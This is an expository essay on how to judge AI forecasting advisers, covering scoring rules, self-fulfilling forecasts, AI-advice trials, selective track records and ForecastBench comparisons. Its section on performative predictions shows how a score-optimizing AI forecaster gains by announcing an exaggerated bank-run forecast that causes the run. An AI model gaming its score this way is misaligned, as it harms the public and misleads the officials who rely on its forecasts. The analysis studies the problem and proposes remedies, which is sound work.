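The official could ask the system only for a recommendation and reward it if the advice turns out well. Chen and colleagues prove that this works without a lottery for a broad class of clients, including anyone who wants the best result on average.

One way to score a system that recommends a project and forecasts its success is to give it one point if the project succeeds and subtract the forecast's Brier score. If the system honestly reports its probability p of success, its expected score is p − p(1 − p) = p², so it scores best by recommending the project with the highest p.

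| Recommendation | Stated chance of success | Expected points |
|---|---|---|
| Network | 60% (honest) | 0.36 |
| Network | 80% (exaggerated) | 0.32 |
| Stockpile | 10% (honest) | 0.01 |

The ministry could get the same effect by selling shares to the system, each of which pays out if the project succeeds. The system should buy at any price below its estimate of a share's value, so the price at which it stops buying reveals that estimate.

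Rules like these, called decision scoring rules, can elicit which option is best and how good it is on average, but very little else. They give the system no reason to be honest about how the stockpile would have done. They also can't strictly reward honesty about details, such as whether the network's value comes from many small outbreaks or one rare catastrophe, without giving the system a reason to recommend a project whose details are easier to predict. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) cites results by Othman and Sandholm and by Oesterheld and Conitzer showing that the score has to align with what the decision maker values. For the memo, the ministry would first have to decide how many ordinary deaths it would accept in exchange for protection against a catastrophe, and then build that tradeoff into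 the score.

The adviser might also have its own stake in the decision. Boutilier's *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts* (2011) studies such advisers and proposes compensating them when the client picks an option they like less. That requires knowing how much they care which option is picked. A ministry might estimate this for a consultant who owns shares in a sequencing company, but it has no good way to estimate it for an AI system.

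### Forecasts that change what they predict

Most research on proper scores assumes that the forecast doesn't affect the event. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) traces this assumption to a 1956 paper by McCarthy, who stated it explicitly. The assumption fails whenever people act on a published forecast, even if nobody is choosing between options.

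Oesterheld and colleagues give the example of a newspaper whose AI system forecasts whether a bank will suffer a run. Readers see the forecast and decide whether to withdraw their money. If the system publishes probability p, the true probability becomes

p − 1.5(p − 0.1)(p − 0.6)(p − 0.9).

A forecast is honest here if it matches what the system expects after publication. Three forecasts do:

| Published forecast | True chance of a run after publication | Expected Brier score |
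|---|---|---|
| 0% | 8.1% | 0.081 |
| 10% (honest) | 10% | 0.090 |
| 60% (honest) | 60% | 0.240 |
| 90% (honest) | 90% | 0.090 |
| 100% | 94.6% | 0.054 |

A system gets the best score by announcing that a bank run is certain, which makes the run very likely. If it had published 10% instead, the bank would probably have survived.

Weaker influence causes smaller errors of the same kind. Suppose each extra percentage point in the forecast raises the true probability by 0.2 points. The forecast with the best expected Brier score is then too extreme by 0.2 times its distance from 50%, so a system that optimizes this score publishes 90% when its own estimate of the true probability is 82%. Exaggerating improves the expected score because it makes the outcome more certain and therefore easier to predict.

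Oesterheld and colleagues prove that every strictly proper score has this flaw in some cases, even when only one honest forecast exists. For yes-or-no questions, they can design a score that makes the error as small as they like, but that score must reward accuracy near some probabilities vastly more than near others, which makes it impractical. With three or more possible outcomes, no proper score can guarantee an arbitrarily small error. In 948 simulated cases with five outcomes, the average error under the Brier score was about equal to moving 7 percentage points of probability from one outcome to another. They chose the simulated cases at random, so that figure doesn't show how large the errors would be for real forecasts.

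A forecast can also prompt action that prevents the predicted event. Suppose a measles epidemic has a 60% chance if the ministry does nothing and 10% if it runs a vaccination campaign, and the ministry runs one whenever the forecast is 30% or more. No public forecast can be accurate, because a forecast of 30% or more lowers the true chance to 10%, while any lower forecast leaves it at 60%. The best-scoring forecast is 30%, which triggers the campaign and is 20 points too high. A forecast of 60% is just as useful to the ministry because it triggers the same campaign, but its expected Brier score is much worse (0.34 instead of 0.13, where lower is better).

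The official could seal a random tenth of the forecasts until the outcomes are known, and score only those. If the system can't predict which ones she will seal, it will score best by stating what will happen if nobody reads the forecast. In the measles case that is 60%, the number she needs. The drawback is that nobody gets the warning one time in ten.

*Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (Chan, 2022) offers a simple class of scores that removes the incentive to manipulate within a particular model. Oesterheld and colleagues suggest changing the training instead, so that at each step the developer treats the true probability as fixed and moves the forecast slightly towards it. This tends to end at an honest forecast, and the system never chooses between honest forecasts to get a better score. In the bank example, the forecast would settle at 10% if it started below 60% and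 at 90% if it started above, so an unlucky start could still produce a bank run.

All these results concern what a score rewards, and a system may not respond to that reward. A system trained only on past events has had no chance to learn that its forecasts can influence events, but one trained on the outcomes of its published forecasts might learn this.

### Replaying history in a computer game

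According to an Astral Codex Ten article, the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI systems on conditional questions about a year before the article was published and found that they did significantly worse than on ordinary questions. The systems seemed not to fully understand conditional questions. The article gives no scores, and the models tested have since been replaced. In 2026, researchers at the institute still thought AI systems were worse at these questions than top superforecasters, and they were preparing a better test.

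Checking a causal forecast requires running the same world twice, with and without the change. *ForecastBench-Sim* (Lee, Merrill and Karger, 2026) uses Freeciv, a free strategy game in which civilisations build cities, trade and fight. A model reads a report on the game at turn 60 and forecasts, for example, whether a civilisation will have more than 25 cities at turn 240. To test causal forecasts, the researchers copy the saved game, change one thing in the copy and play both versions on. They have tried switching a civilisation's government to a republic and adding 500 gold to its treasury.

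All nine models in this part of the study forecast the altered game better when they were told about the change than when they weren't. Average gains ranged from 0.029 to 0.057 for the republic and from 0.013 to 0.062 for the gold.

The researchers also checked that the models were responding to the change itself, not just to the word "if". Claude Opus 4.5 had a Brier score of 0.169 on ordinary questions and 0.165 when the question contained a condition that changed nothing. When the condition was a switch to a republic, it scored 0.360, much worse than answering 50% every time. This is consistent with the gains if the new government made the game much harder to predict, so that knowing about the switch improved the forecast but still left it bad. Either way, a model with that score would be a poor guide to whether a civilisation should become a republic.

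Lee and colleagues call these results demonstrations, and they haven't yet released the conditional questions needed for comparison with the causal ones. The game also has fixed rules and computer opponents that don't adapt as people would. On ordinary questions, the nine models' average Brier scores ranged from 0.220 to 0.313, so even the best model did only modestly better than always forecasting 50%.

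Replays could eventually also let researchers score a forecast of 30% against how often the event happened, instead of against a single yes or no. The researchers propose doing this by running the same game many times with different random events. They also suggest using simulated epidemics. The ministry could compare a thousand simulated outbreaks that include the sewage network with a thousand that don't. But whoever wrote the simulation would have to decide how soon a new virus shows up in sewage, which is one of the things the ministry wants to know.

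### What advice did for 640 businesses

Researchers can also test advice without scoring forecasts, by giving it to randomly chosen people and comparing their results with those of people who didn't get it. Otis, Clarke and colleagues (2024), in *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance*, did this with 640 small-business owners in Kenya, whose businesses ranged from fast-food stalls to poultry farms. Half got unlimited access on WhatsApp to an adviser built on GPT-4, which answered each question with three to five practical suggestions. The others got a standard business guide, so that both groups received some help. The trial ran from May to November 2023, and 80% of the owners had never used generative AI (*How AI Helps the Best and Hurts the Rest*, MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East).

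The owners reported their revenue and profits in three surveys beforehand and four over the two months afterwards. Otis and colleagues combined the figures into an index and measured effects in standard deviations, a unit based on how much the index varies between businesses.

| Group | Effect of the AI adviser | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| All owners | +0.05 | −0.06 to +0.16 |
| Below the median beforehand | −0.09 | −0.15 to −0.03 |
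| Above the median beforehand | +0.19 | −0.02 to +0.38 |

The average effect could easily be zero. The adviser lowered revenue and profits by nearly 10% for the weaker businesses. It seems to have raised them by about 15% for the stronger ones, but the confidence interval for that estimate includes zero. The difference between the two groups is more certain (p = 0.013), and the researchers had planned the comparison in advance.

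The 2024 version of the paper suggested that the gap between weaker and stronger owners arose because the weaker ones had asked for help with harder problems. The later journal version, *The Uneven Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Entrepreneurial Performance*, finds that neither the questions nor the advice explained the gap, and that the owners differed in which suggestions they carried out. Every reply contained several suggestions, so owners who had asked for help because they lacked judgement still had to do much of the judging themselves.

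This finding matters for the sewage memo, which could help a ministry that can tell the memo's good ideas from its bad ones and harm a ministry that can't. A perfect forecasting record would not reveal that difference. But the trial tested an old model for two months on questions such as how to price milk, so it gives little idea of how current systems would affect a ministry's long-term strategy.

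Most newer trials don't measure whether AI advice leaves people better off. *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026) had people decide how much of a possible £97 prize to give to charity after talking to ChatGPT-5.5, another person or nobody. Neither kind of advice changed what they gave. *Do People Follow AI Advice?* (2026) tested whether people in Korea would change their portfolios after getting a pension recommendation from one of two GPT models, one bolder than the other, with or without reasons, but not whether following the advice made them better off. *Mapping AI into Production* told some of 515 startups how other firms had reorganised around AI. Those startups found 44% more uses for AI than the rest, but what they received was information about AI, not advice from it.

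Two trials closer to the Kenyan one are under way. One gives entrepreneurs in Kampala a language model as a mentor (Anderson 2026, *Testing an LLM-Based Intervention Tool in Uganda*). The other has a final survey planned for 2027 (Cirera 2026, *The impact of an AI platform advisor on informal firms in Indonesia*).

### Where a ministry could draw lots

A ministry can't assign half of itself to a control group, but it could run randomised trials on the many small decisions it makes. *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (2026) lists several designs for such trials. The ministry could randomly decide, case by case, whether an officer sees the system's advice before choosing which clinics to inspect. Or it could introduce a new tool to its regional offices in random order, so that every office eventually gets it and the later ones serve as a comparison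 for the earlier ones.

The sewage network could work this way. If sixty treatment plants join over three years, the official can choose the order at random and compare how early she hears of measles in districts with and without sampling. Her result would probably understate the benefit, since an alarm in one district also alerts doctors in neighboring districts.

Choosing by lottery does little harm when the options are nearly equally good. If one laboratory's bid looks $20,000 better than another's, taking the worse bid 5% of the time costs $1,000 per decision on average. If the better pandemic plan would save 2,000 more lives, the same lottery would lose 100 lives on average. No minister would agree to that in return for one very noisy score, and few people would want them to.

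So for the choice between the network and the stockpile, the forecast for the rejected project will never get a score. The official could still build a record from clinics, laboratories and treatment plants, where lotteries reward the system for being honest about every option. But if the system can tell which decisions the ministry makes by lottery, that record won't show whether the system is honest about the other decisions.

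## Selective answers, vague claims and reinterpretation after the fact

The official will need years to build her own record, so the first one she sees will probably come from the company that sells the system. Suppose its brochure reports a Brier score of 0.05 on fifty resolved questions, where always answering 50% would score 0.25. Even if every forecast is genuine and every score is correct, the record could make the system look better than it is, because the company chose what to include.

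### Answering only the easy questions

Suppose the system could have answered a hundred questions, half about events with a true probability of 5% and half about toss-ups. If it always states the true probability, its expected score is 0.05 × 0.95 = 0.0475 on the first half and 0.25 on the second, or about 0.149 overall. If it answers only the first half, its expected score is 0.0475, an improvement of about two thirds with no change in skill.

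Coverage is the share of the questions put to a forecaster that it answered, here 50%. It means little if the forecaster also wrote the questions, because it can choose ones that make good calibration easy. Open Philanthropy's *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* gives the example of predicting, with 50% confidence, that a fair coin will come up heads. Someone who repeats this forecast over many flips will be very well calibrated without showing any forecasting skill.

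Coverage also affects rankings. In a forecasting tournament that Metaculus held in summer 2025, one bot came 37th out of 551 entrants. According to *AI forecasting in 2026* (2026), it also came 37th among the 51 entrants who had forecast more than three quarters of the questions. Entrants collect points question by question, so those who answer only a few have little chance of ranking high. A company could truthfully report this result as the top 7% of all entrants or the bottom third of those who forecast most of the questions.

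Answering only a small share of the questions can itself be a sign of low skill. In *A neglected dimension of good forecasting judgment* (2017), Merkle, Steyvers and colleagues found that good forecasters tend to answer more questions than bad ones, and built a statistical model that uses this to estimate skill. They studied people, who have limited time. An AI system can answer a hundred questions almost for free, so its supplier has less excuse for leaving questions unanswered.

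The simplest remedy is to fill in the missing answers. The result depends on what the official fills in:

| Treatment of the fifty unanswered toss-ups | Overall Brier score |
|---|---|
| Leave them out | 0.0475 |
| Fill in 50% | 0.149 |
| Fill in the base rate for all hundred questions, 27.5% | 0.174 |

If the official fills in 50% for each skipped question, the system can't improve its expected score by skipping, because an honest forecast never has an expected score worse than the 0.25 that 50% gets. She could instead fill in the median forecast of a crowd. The system would then do best by skipping any question on which the crowd's forecast is likely to be better than its own, which is sensible for an adviser. But a system that skipped everything would get the crowd's score without making any forecasts, so she would also have to check what share of the questions it answered.

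She could also subtract the crowd's score on the same questions. If the crowd is perfect as well, the perfect forecaster gets zero on either half, and the advantage of picking easy questions disappears. This requires crowd forecasts, and the company could still pick questions on which the crowd did badly. FutureSearch selects questions in a similar way when it trades. The Hindustan Times reported in September 2026 that it bets on questions where its AI's forecast differs from the market's. Such selectivity is reasonable for an investor, but a ministry can't choose which outbreaks it has to deal with.

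An AI adviser should sometimes decline to answer, for example when a question is badly worded or depends on documents the system hasn't seen. Declining lets the official take the question to somebody else, and a score that penalized honest refusals would encourage bluffing. But the system should decline before the outcome is known, and the refusal should stay in the record. The official could also ask for a number anyway, with a note that the system has nothing to add to the base rate, to distinguish a well-researched 50% from an uninformed one.

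### Questions that haven't resolved yet

A company can also make its system look more accurate than it is by reporting early. Suppose it asks the system whether each of a hundred events will happen by the end of 2029, three years away, and each has a 50% chance of happening by then. After one year, about 17 have happened. The others could still happen, so every question resolved so far has resolved yes. On those questions, a system that gave all hundred events a 90% chance scores 0.01, and one that gave the correct 50% scores 0.25. By the deadline, the first system's score will have worsened to 0.41, while the second's will still be 0.25.

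The official can prevent this by counting a question only after its deadline, even if the answer came early. She then waits longer for a score, and long-range questions will be missing from the record for years. ForecastBench has a similar problem. Only a fraction of its questions have resolved, and Good Judgment points out that those are mostly the ones with the shortest horizons.

### Choosing the version that did best

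An AI company may try twenty combinations of model, instructions and search tools, and advertise whichever scores best. If all twenty are equally good and each score has a standard error of 0.01, the top scorer will look about 0.019 better than it is. Detecting a real difference only slightly larger than that takes about 440 questions.

A standard error of 0.01 is also generous. It takes nearly 600 independent questions for the calibrated forecaster who always says 80% or 20%. With a hundred questions, the best of twenty would look about 0.045 better than it is. (These figures assume that the versions make independent errors. Versions that answer the same questions will partly share their luck, and with a correlation of 0.75 between their scores, the illusion is half as large.)

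Research papers seldom report discarded versions. An exception is *Attention at Absolute Zero* (2026), a machine-learning paper whose researchers put odds on their own results. They gave a 55% chance that their program would learn exactly the 62 rules behind a benchmark in every run. They count this as a hit because the final build did so, but they disclose that the first three builds learned between 10 and 7,938 extra rules. The forecast's Brier score is 0.20 if only the final build counts, and the average would be 0.28 if each of the four builds counted separately.

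The paper also shows why someone must decide in advance which forecast counts. The researchers first gave another experiment a 55% chance of success, then lowered it to 35%, and the experiment failed. They scored the first forecast, which gave them a penalty of 0.30 instead of the 0.12 they would have received for the second.

A company that runs enough versions of a system can produce a perfect forecasting record without any skill. For example, it could have 1,024 copies predict ten coin tosses, each giving a different sequence of answers. One copy would get all ten right, and the company could show customers only that copy's dated predictions. Swindlers have sold share tips this way, though they had to mail many letters to do it.

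The official can guard against this by having the company name one version before the test, or by retesting the best-scoring version on new questions. Either takes time, and the company may have replaced the system by the time she finishes. She could instead score whatever version the company was selling on each date. That record would continue through upgrades, but she would learn more from it about the company's habits than about the model she is about to use.

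### What "a serious possibility" meant

In 1951 American intelligence analysts judged that a Soviet-bloc attack on Yugoslavia that year was "a serious possibility". Sherman Kent, who had worked on the estimate at the CIA, wrote in *Words of Estimative Probability* (1964) that a State Department official asked him what the phrase meant. Kent said his own estimate was about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack. This startled the official, who had assumed much lower odds. Kent then asked the colleagues who had approved the wording what odds they had meant, and their answers ranged from 20% to 80%.

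No attack came, so the estimate's Brier score is 0.04 if it meant 20% and 0.64 if it meant 80%. If analysts can choose the meaning afterwards, they can claim to have warned of an attack or to have doubted one, depending on what happened.

Kent's remedy was to tie words to numbers, so that "probable", for instance, would mean about 75%, give or take 12 points. Some colleagues disliked this, partly because numbers can suggest more precision than the evidence supports. Giving a range partly addresses that complaint, but whoever scores the record still has to pick a number within the range.

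Forecasts can be vague about the event as well as its probability. Open Philanthropy collected old long-range forecasts and found many that nobody could grade. One from 1964 predicted that reliable weather forecasts would be in use between 1972 and 1988 but didn't define "reliable". Others were precise but still hard to check. A 1967 forecast put the number of Americans aged 14 and older in 2000 at about 232 million. Researchers found two sources for the actual number, but they disagreed substantially, and one counted only people aged 15 and older.

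### Turning old prose into numbers

In *Using Inferred Probabilities to Measure the Accuracy of Imprecise Forecasts* (2012), Lehner and colleagues proposed scoring vague forecasts by having several readers each estimate the probability that the text implies, setting aside their own opinion of the event. If three readers infer 60%, 70% and 80%, the forecast is recorded as 70%. Lehner and colleagues applied the method to fourteen documents on complex political subjects.

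Having readers infer probabilities from a text makes it possible to score writers who never agreed to a test, but the writers can always object that they meant something else. A wide spread in the readers' estimates, such as 20% to 80%, also shows the client that the sentence was no help, whatever happened next. The readers, like the graders of old decisions, need to make their estimates without knowing the outcome.

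Mandel and Barnes had better material for *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence* (2014). In a Canadian government unit that wrote assessments of the Middle East and Africa, analysts had attached numerical probabilities to their judgements in drafts, although the finished reports gave only words. Mandel and Barnes compared 1,514 of these forecasts with what happened. The overall Brier score was 0.074, which breaks down as follows:

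uncertainty 0.240 + calibration error 0.016 − discrimination 0.182 = 0.074

These are very good results. Senior analysts were better than junior ones at distinguishing events that would happen from those that wouldn't. Most of the calibration error came from underconfidence, with likely events happening more often than the analysts had predicted. Making the probabilities more extreme removed much of this error.

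However, the analysts mostly forecast what they chose to write about, and nobody else forecast the same events for comparison. A score of 0.074 could reflect great skill or many easy questions, such as whether a secure government would last another six months. The analysts seldom gave probabilities between 40% and 60%, perhaps because they were willing to commit themselves, or perhaps because they left the most uncertain questions out of their reports. Mandel and Barnes also scored only forecasts with clear outcomes, and Barnes had managed the unit. These limitations don't make the result wrong, but a supplier could get an equally good score from an ordinary system by choosing easy questions.

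### "Almost right"

Reinterpretation after the fact can make even a clearly worded forecast look more accurate than it was. For *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), Tetlock collected forecasts from 284 experts on politics and economics over many years and went back to them once the outcomes were known. Experts whose forecasts had failed defended them in several ways. They said that the predicted event had almost happened, that it would still happen and they were wrong only on timing, that something unforeseeable had upset a sound analysis, or that the conditions for the forecast had never quite been met. Experts whose forecasts had succeeded rarely volunteered that they had almost been wrong.

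Any of these defences can be true. In 1995 Quebec voted against independence by about one percentage point, so an expert who had expected independence was almost right. But a probability already allows for bad luck. An expert who gave independence a 60% chance scores 0.36, which is a mild penalty. Giving the expert further credit for the near miss would count the same bad luck twice.

The official can give fair credit for near misses if she asks for more detail beforehand. She could have asked for a forecast of the vote share and scored the error. For timing, she could ask for the chance that an event happens by each of several dates. Suppose an adviser says 20% by the end of 2027, 50% by 2029 and 80% by 2032, and the event happens in 2030. The three Brier scores are 0.04, 0.25 and 0.04. Someone who had said 90% for every date would get 0.81, 0.81 and 0.01, so he would be fairly penalized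 for being "wrong only on timing". This method requires more questions, and more work from whoever answers them.

People also misremember their own forecasts. Before President Nixon's trips to China and the Soviet Union in 1972, the psychologists Baruch Fischhoff and Ruth Beyth had students estimate the chances of various outcomes. Afterwards, when students believed an event had happened, they tended to remember giving it a higher probability than they had. Written records of an AI system's forecasts prevent this, provided the official reads the original number before the explanation of it.

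### How the makers of AI 2027 graded themselves

In April 2025 the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published *AI 2027*, a month-by-month story of how AI might develop. It mixes numbers with vaguer claims, such as that AI agents will "struggle to get widespread usage". In the AXRP podcast interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland, one of the story's writers, says they faced a trade-off, because vague statements are more likely to be true but specific ones are worth making even when a given one is unlikely.

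The AI Futures Project graded the predictions for 2025 in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (February 2026). For each numerical prediction, the group estimated how fast progress had been compared with the scenario. In one of the simpler cases, the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing software bugs, was predicted to rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025 but reached 74.5%. Overall, the group estimated that progress had run at about 65% of the predicted pace.

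That figure depends on choices nobody had fixed in advance. Seven of the fifteen predictions were about computing power, so the group averaged by category to keep that subject from dominating. Counting every prediction equally would have given a mean of 75% or a median of 84%. The group's reason is sensible, and its method gave a less flattering number.

It was also unclear which forecast to grade for the length of coding tasks that AI systems can complete. Progress was 1.04 times the pace in the group's April 2025 model, but only 0.66 times the pace on the graph they had published, which contained an error. They reported both figures. A less scrupulous forecaster could have corrected the graph and reported only the 1.04.

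The group had no reliable measurement of how much AI speeds up AI research, so it used its own estimates for both the forecast and the outcome. A study that came out after the story persuaded the group that it had overestimated the speed-up in early 2025. The AI Futures Project explained to a reader that its estimate for late 2025 was therefore about the same as its original estimate for the start of the year. A commenter on the blog Second Thoughts, apparently one of the graders, attributed the forecast's very low mark of 17% mostly to this revision of the starting level.

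The statements without numbers left more room for judgement. The story predicted that coding agents would take instructions through office chat programs such as Slack and Teams. The graders saw no especially large use of those programs but thought the "spirit of the prediction" was correct, since people were using agents more autonomously. They were stricter about other claims, saying that the leading company's lead was nearer zero to two months than the story's three to nine, and that several claims had already been true when they published them. A reader in the discussion of *Grading AI 2027's 2025 predictions* on LessWrong added that nobody can grade a claim that a model is aligned until something goes wrong.

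*Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026) regraded the predictions later in the year and put the pace at 70% to 90%. Part of that rise may come from a change in what the group graded, since they dropped the mid-2025 benchmark predictions, including the SWE-bench miss, and the late-2025 computing predictions. The largest error was now about how much the public cares about AI. A survey showed no change, but AI seemed much more prominent to the group than a year before, so they wondered whether they should have picked a better measure. They may well be right, but they would have had less reason to look for another measure if the survey had supported their prediction.

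"Roughly on track, just going a bit slower" sounds like one of Tetlock's defences, but the group puts a number on the delay and applies it to the remaining forecasts. One milestone is a system so good at programming that the leading AI company would rather fire its human programmers than stop using AI for coding. It would arrive in mid-2027 at 75% of the story's pace and in early 2028 at 60%, so the choice of weights and measures can move the remaining forecast by more than half a year.

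Outsiders used their own methods and reached different verdicts. In autumn 2025, *Checking in on AI-2027* (2025) estimated that events were running about one month behind the scenario. *AI 2027 tracker* (2026) follows 53 predictions and rates 27 of them, or 51%, as confirmed, ahead or on track. Excluding the 22 rated "emerging" or "not yet testable" would raise the share to 27 of 31, or 87%. The tracker's maker has no connection with the AI Futures Project, but he checks his ratings against its grading where he can, so the two sets of ratings aren't fully independent.

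### Language models as graders of pundits

Grading one scenario by hand takes days, and a columnist may make hundreds of predictions in a career. In 2025 and 2026 several people used language models to do the grading. One automated system extracted every prediction the hosts had made on the technology podcast *All-In* and graded each using web searches. Most hosts did little better than a coin flip. The Economist has used AI to check the forecasts in its own editorials, and the startup Preseen is trying to score news pundits to decide which ones its forecasting system should draw on, according to the Hindustan Times.

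The first step in scoring a track record is to find the predictions, and models do this inconsistently. *Who's track record of AI predictions would you like to see* describes an effort to automate an earlier hand-scoring of forecasts by science fiction writers. In one such trial, GPT-4o extracted between 6 and 17 predictions from the same Isaac Asimov article, even with its settings fixed to reduce randomness. A newer model, o1, extracted between 12 and 17. The score will change from run to run if the missed predictions are mostly timid or mostly wrong.

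Models are more reliable at deciding what happened, at least when the questions are well written. Paleka and colleagues found that a model with web access resolved questions drawn from news articles with more than 95% accuracy, and half the discrepancies came from contradictory information online. Bosse and colleagues estimated a similar error rate for their system. Neither result covers the harder task of working out what a speaker, such as a talk-show guest, meant.

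Small rates of grading error also matter more than they seem to. A forecaster who says 95% and is right 95% of the time has an expected Brier score of 0.0475. If the grader gets 5% of outcomes backwards, that score worsens to 0.088. The score of someone who says 50% to everything doesn't change, so grading errors narrow the gap between a very good forecaster and a useless one. World Monitor (2026), which publishes scores for its own forecasts, reported in October that an audit had found errors in those scores, including outcomes recorded without reading the data that decided them.

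Pundits rarely give probabilities, which limits what even a perfect grader could conclude. As Open Philanthropy notes, the same record of half right and half wrong suggests overconfidence if the predictions were made at 90% confidence, but good calibration if they were made at 50%. Comparing the podcast hosts with a coin flip doesn't work either, because their predictions weren't all toss-ups. One host went from 40% right in 2020 to 68% in 2025, but he may just have started predicting likelier things.

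A track record's score also depends on how partial successes are counted. The State of AI Report (2026) has graded 69 of its own predictions, with 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses. It reports a score of 48%, or 57% with half credit for partial hits. Excluding the partial hits would make the score 59%, and counting them as full hits would make it 67%.

Human graders also have trouble with loose wording. *2025 in AI predictions* gives a rating of "mostly false" to Elon Musk's statement that AI would "probably" be smarter than any single human within a year, but acknowledges that the uneven abilities of AI systems make the statement hard to judge. The same list includes a 60% forecast that one of OpenAI's o-series models would solve a famous open problem in mathematics in 2025. This did not happen, so anyone can calculate the forecast's Brier score, which is 0.36.

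### A minimum standard for a record

Before she gives the brochure's 0.05 any weight, the official could ask for four things.

Somebody other than the company should set the questions, so that the company can't pick easy subjects and its coverage can be measured against a list. But an outsider's questions may have little to do with sewage or vaccines, so the ministry could write some itself and keep them secret until the test.

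The company should also give each answer to a third party before the outcome is known, along with the date, the system version and the exact wording. Everyone should agree beforehand whether the first forecast, the last or the average over time will count.

The record must include all results, including refusals, discarded versions and unresolved questions. Dates alone can't ensure this, because the company with 1,024 copies could submit 1,024 sealed envelopes and open only the right one. The third party therefore has to number the envelopes and eventually open them all. Companies will resist because failed versions reveal how they build their products, but the official could accept the scores without the technical details.

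Finally, someone independent should decide the outcomes. At 15 minutes per question, 440 questions would take 110 hours, and a ministry could share this work with other clients of the same company. A language model could do most of the looking up, with a person checking a random sample and every disputed case. Forethought's *What's Important in "AI for Epistemics"?* (2024) suggests having several organisations with different political affiliations verify such claims, so that more people have a checker they trust.

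Some claims will remain vague, but graders can still commit to a standard in advance. *Situational Awareness a two year scorecard* (2026), which grades a well-known 2024 essay on the future of AI, states in advance what evidence would change each of its verdicts. A grader who does this can still be wrong, but will find it harder to reinterpret a failed prediction later as right in spirit.

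## What the forecasting records of AI systems show

Several public contests come close to the standard the official wants from the company, because an outsider writes the questions and collects the answers before anyone knows the outcomes. As of the end of 2026, their results suggest that the best AI systems forecast about as well as the best people on short, clearly worded questions about public events.

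Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, from November 2026, says that specialised AI forecasters "now equal or beat" top humans on such questions, and that general models like ChatGPT and Claude are about six months behind. There is much better evidence that the specialised forecasters equal top humans than that they beat them.

### How ForecastBench compares people and machines

Each round of ForecastBench, the Forecasting Research Institute's ongoing test, has 500 yes-or-no questions. Half are dataset questions, which a program writes from templates and public statistics such as share prices and counts of armed conflict. The other half are market questions, taken from four forecasting and betting sites. For each market question, entrants see the site's price from ten days before their forecasts are due.

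The human side of the comparison is much smaller. According to Dominus, 39 superforecasters answered one set of questions on 21 July 2024, and 57 of their market questions have resolved. The AI systems have answered different questions since then, so the benchmark has to correct for difficulty. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) gives the formula:

adjusted score = Brier score − difficulty of the question + average difficulty.

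A market question's difficulty is the Brier score of the market price on the day forecasts were due. The superforecasters' median forecasts had a Brier score of 0.0830 on their 57 questions, and the market's was 0.1003. In August 2026 the average difficulty of all market questions was 0.0769, so the superforecasters' adjusted score was 0.0830 − 0.1003 + 0.0769 = 0.0596. That is 75.6% on the Brier Index, where 100% is perfect.

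The last term changes as new questions resolve. The superforecasters had an index of 80.3% in April. They made no new forecasts, but their index had fallen 4.7 points by August because the newer questions had been harder for the market. Index figures can therefore be compared only if they are from the same day.

### The July 2026 result

Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports that several AI systems are statistically indistinguishable from the superforecaster median. The top system, from the company Cassi AI, breaks each question into smaller ones, searches for news, has several models forecast, and uses another model to produce the final forecast. It also ranked above the superforecasters on market questions, the first named system to do so. On 11 August, it scored 76.6% and the superforecasters scored 75.6%.

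The institute tested whether each system was as accurate as the superforecasters overall. The p-value was 0.41 for Cassi, about 0.15 for two entries from xAI and 0.14 for one from Google DeepMind. None of these is small enough to reject equal accuracy, but too little data could also explain that. The institute says the results fit equal accuracy better than an AI lead.

AI systems matched this baseline earlier than forecasters expected. In a survey the institute published in February 2026, the median superforecaster expected AI systems to beat it by 2028, the median expert by 2030 and the median member of the public by 2033. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* reports that many of those superforecasters thought an early AI win would mean little. One reason they gave was that with so many entries, one would eventually pass by chance.

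### Good Judgment's objections

Good Judgment has a commercial interest in superforecasters staying ahead of AI, but some of its objections are strong. Its *Not So Fast* argues that the institute compares improving AI systems with two-year-old forecasts by people who worked largely alone and hardly updated them. In earlier experiments, teams of forecasters beat individuals.

The Forecasting Research Institute agrees that its extrapolation from 2024 gets less reliable with time. It announced a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026, but no results seem to have come out by early December. There is also an argument that the comparison is unfair to the machines. A reader of the post by Bastani and colleagues objected that they were comparing one model with the median of a crowd, which usually beats most of its members. (This applies less to Cassi's system, which already combines several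 models.)

Good Judgment also disputes the institute's reason for valuing market questions, which is that they test judgement about novel events. Two of the institute's examples were whether Messi would outscore Ronaldo at the World Cup and whether July 2026 would be the warmest July on record. Anybody can answer those from a sports database or a temperature series. The criticism is fair for these two questions, but they don't show how many other market questions are like them.

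Early rankings are another problem. The institute's preliminary leaderboard lists a system about ten days after it enters and covers only dataset questions. In July, 17 entries on that leaderboard ranked above the superforecasters. The institute considers these rankings fairly stable, but it makes systems wait 50 days before joining the main leaderboard. Even after 50 days, only about 70% of the systems in the top quarter on market questions stay in that quarter, so a supplier's claim to lead the preliminary leaderboard deserves little weight.

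### Are the systems just copying the market?

An AI system that is given a market price can forecast well by repeating it. GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the market prices it was given, and Good Judgment asks whether the top systems do much more than repeat these prices.

Dominus's August 2026 comparison of 527 entries with the market price found none that did reliably better after correction for the number of tests. The article describes this as a failure to beat the price the entrants were shown, but its test uses the price on the day forecasts were due. That later price was more accurate, with a Brier score of 0.077 against 0.084, and entrants without search tools couldn't have known it. About a quarter of the systems on the main leaderboard scored better than the price they were shown, though nobody has tested how many of them were lucky.

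The institute also runs its own models on the same questions with and without the price:

| Forecaster on market questions | Brier Index |
|---|---|
| The institute's models, without the price | 51.5% |
| The institute's models, with the price | 68.1% |
| Anyone who repeats the price unchanged | 70.9% |

These models barely beat a constant forecast of 50% when they weren't given a market price, and when they were, their forecasts were typically less accurate than the price itself. They lack the search tools of systems like Cassi's, so the table doesn't show how well a commercial system would forecast without a price. A ministry needs to know this because no market exists for most of its questions.

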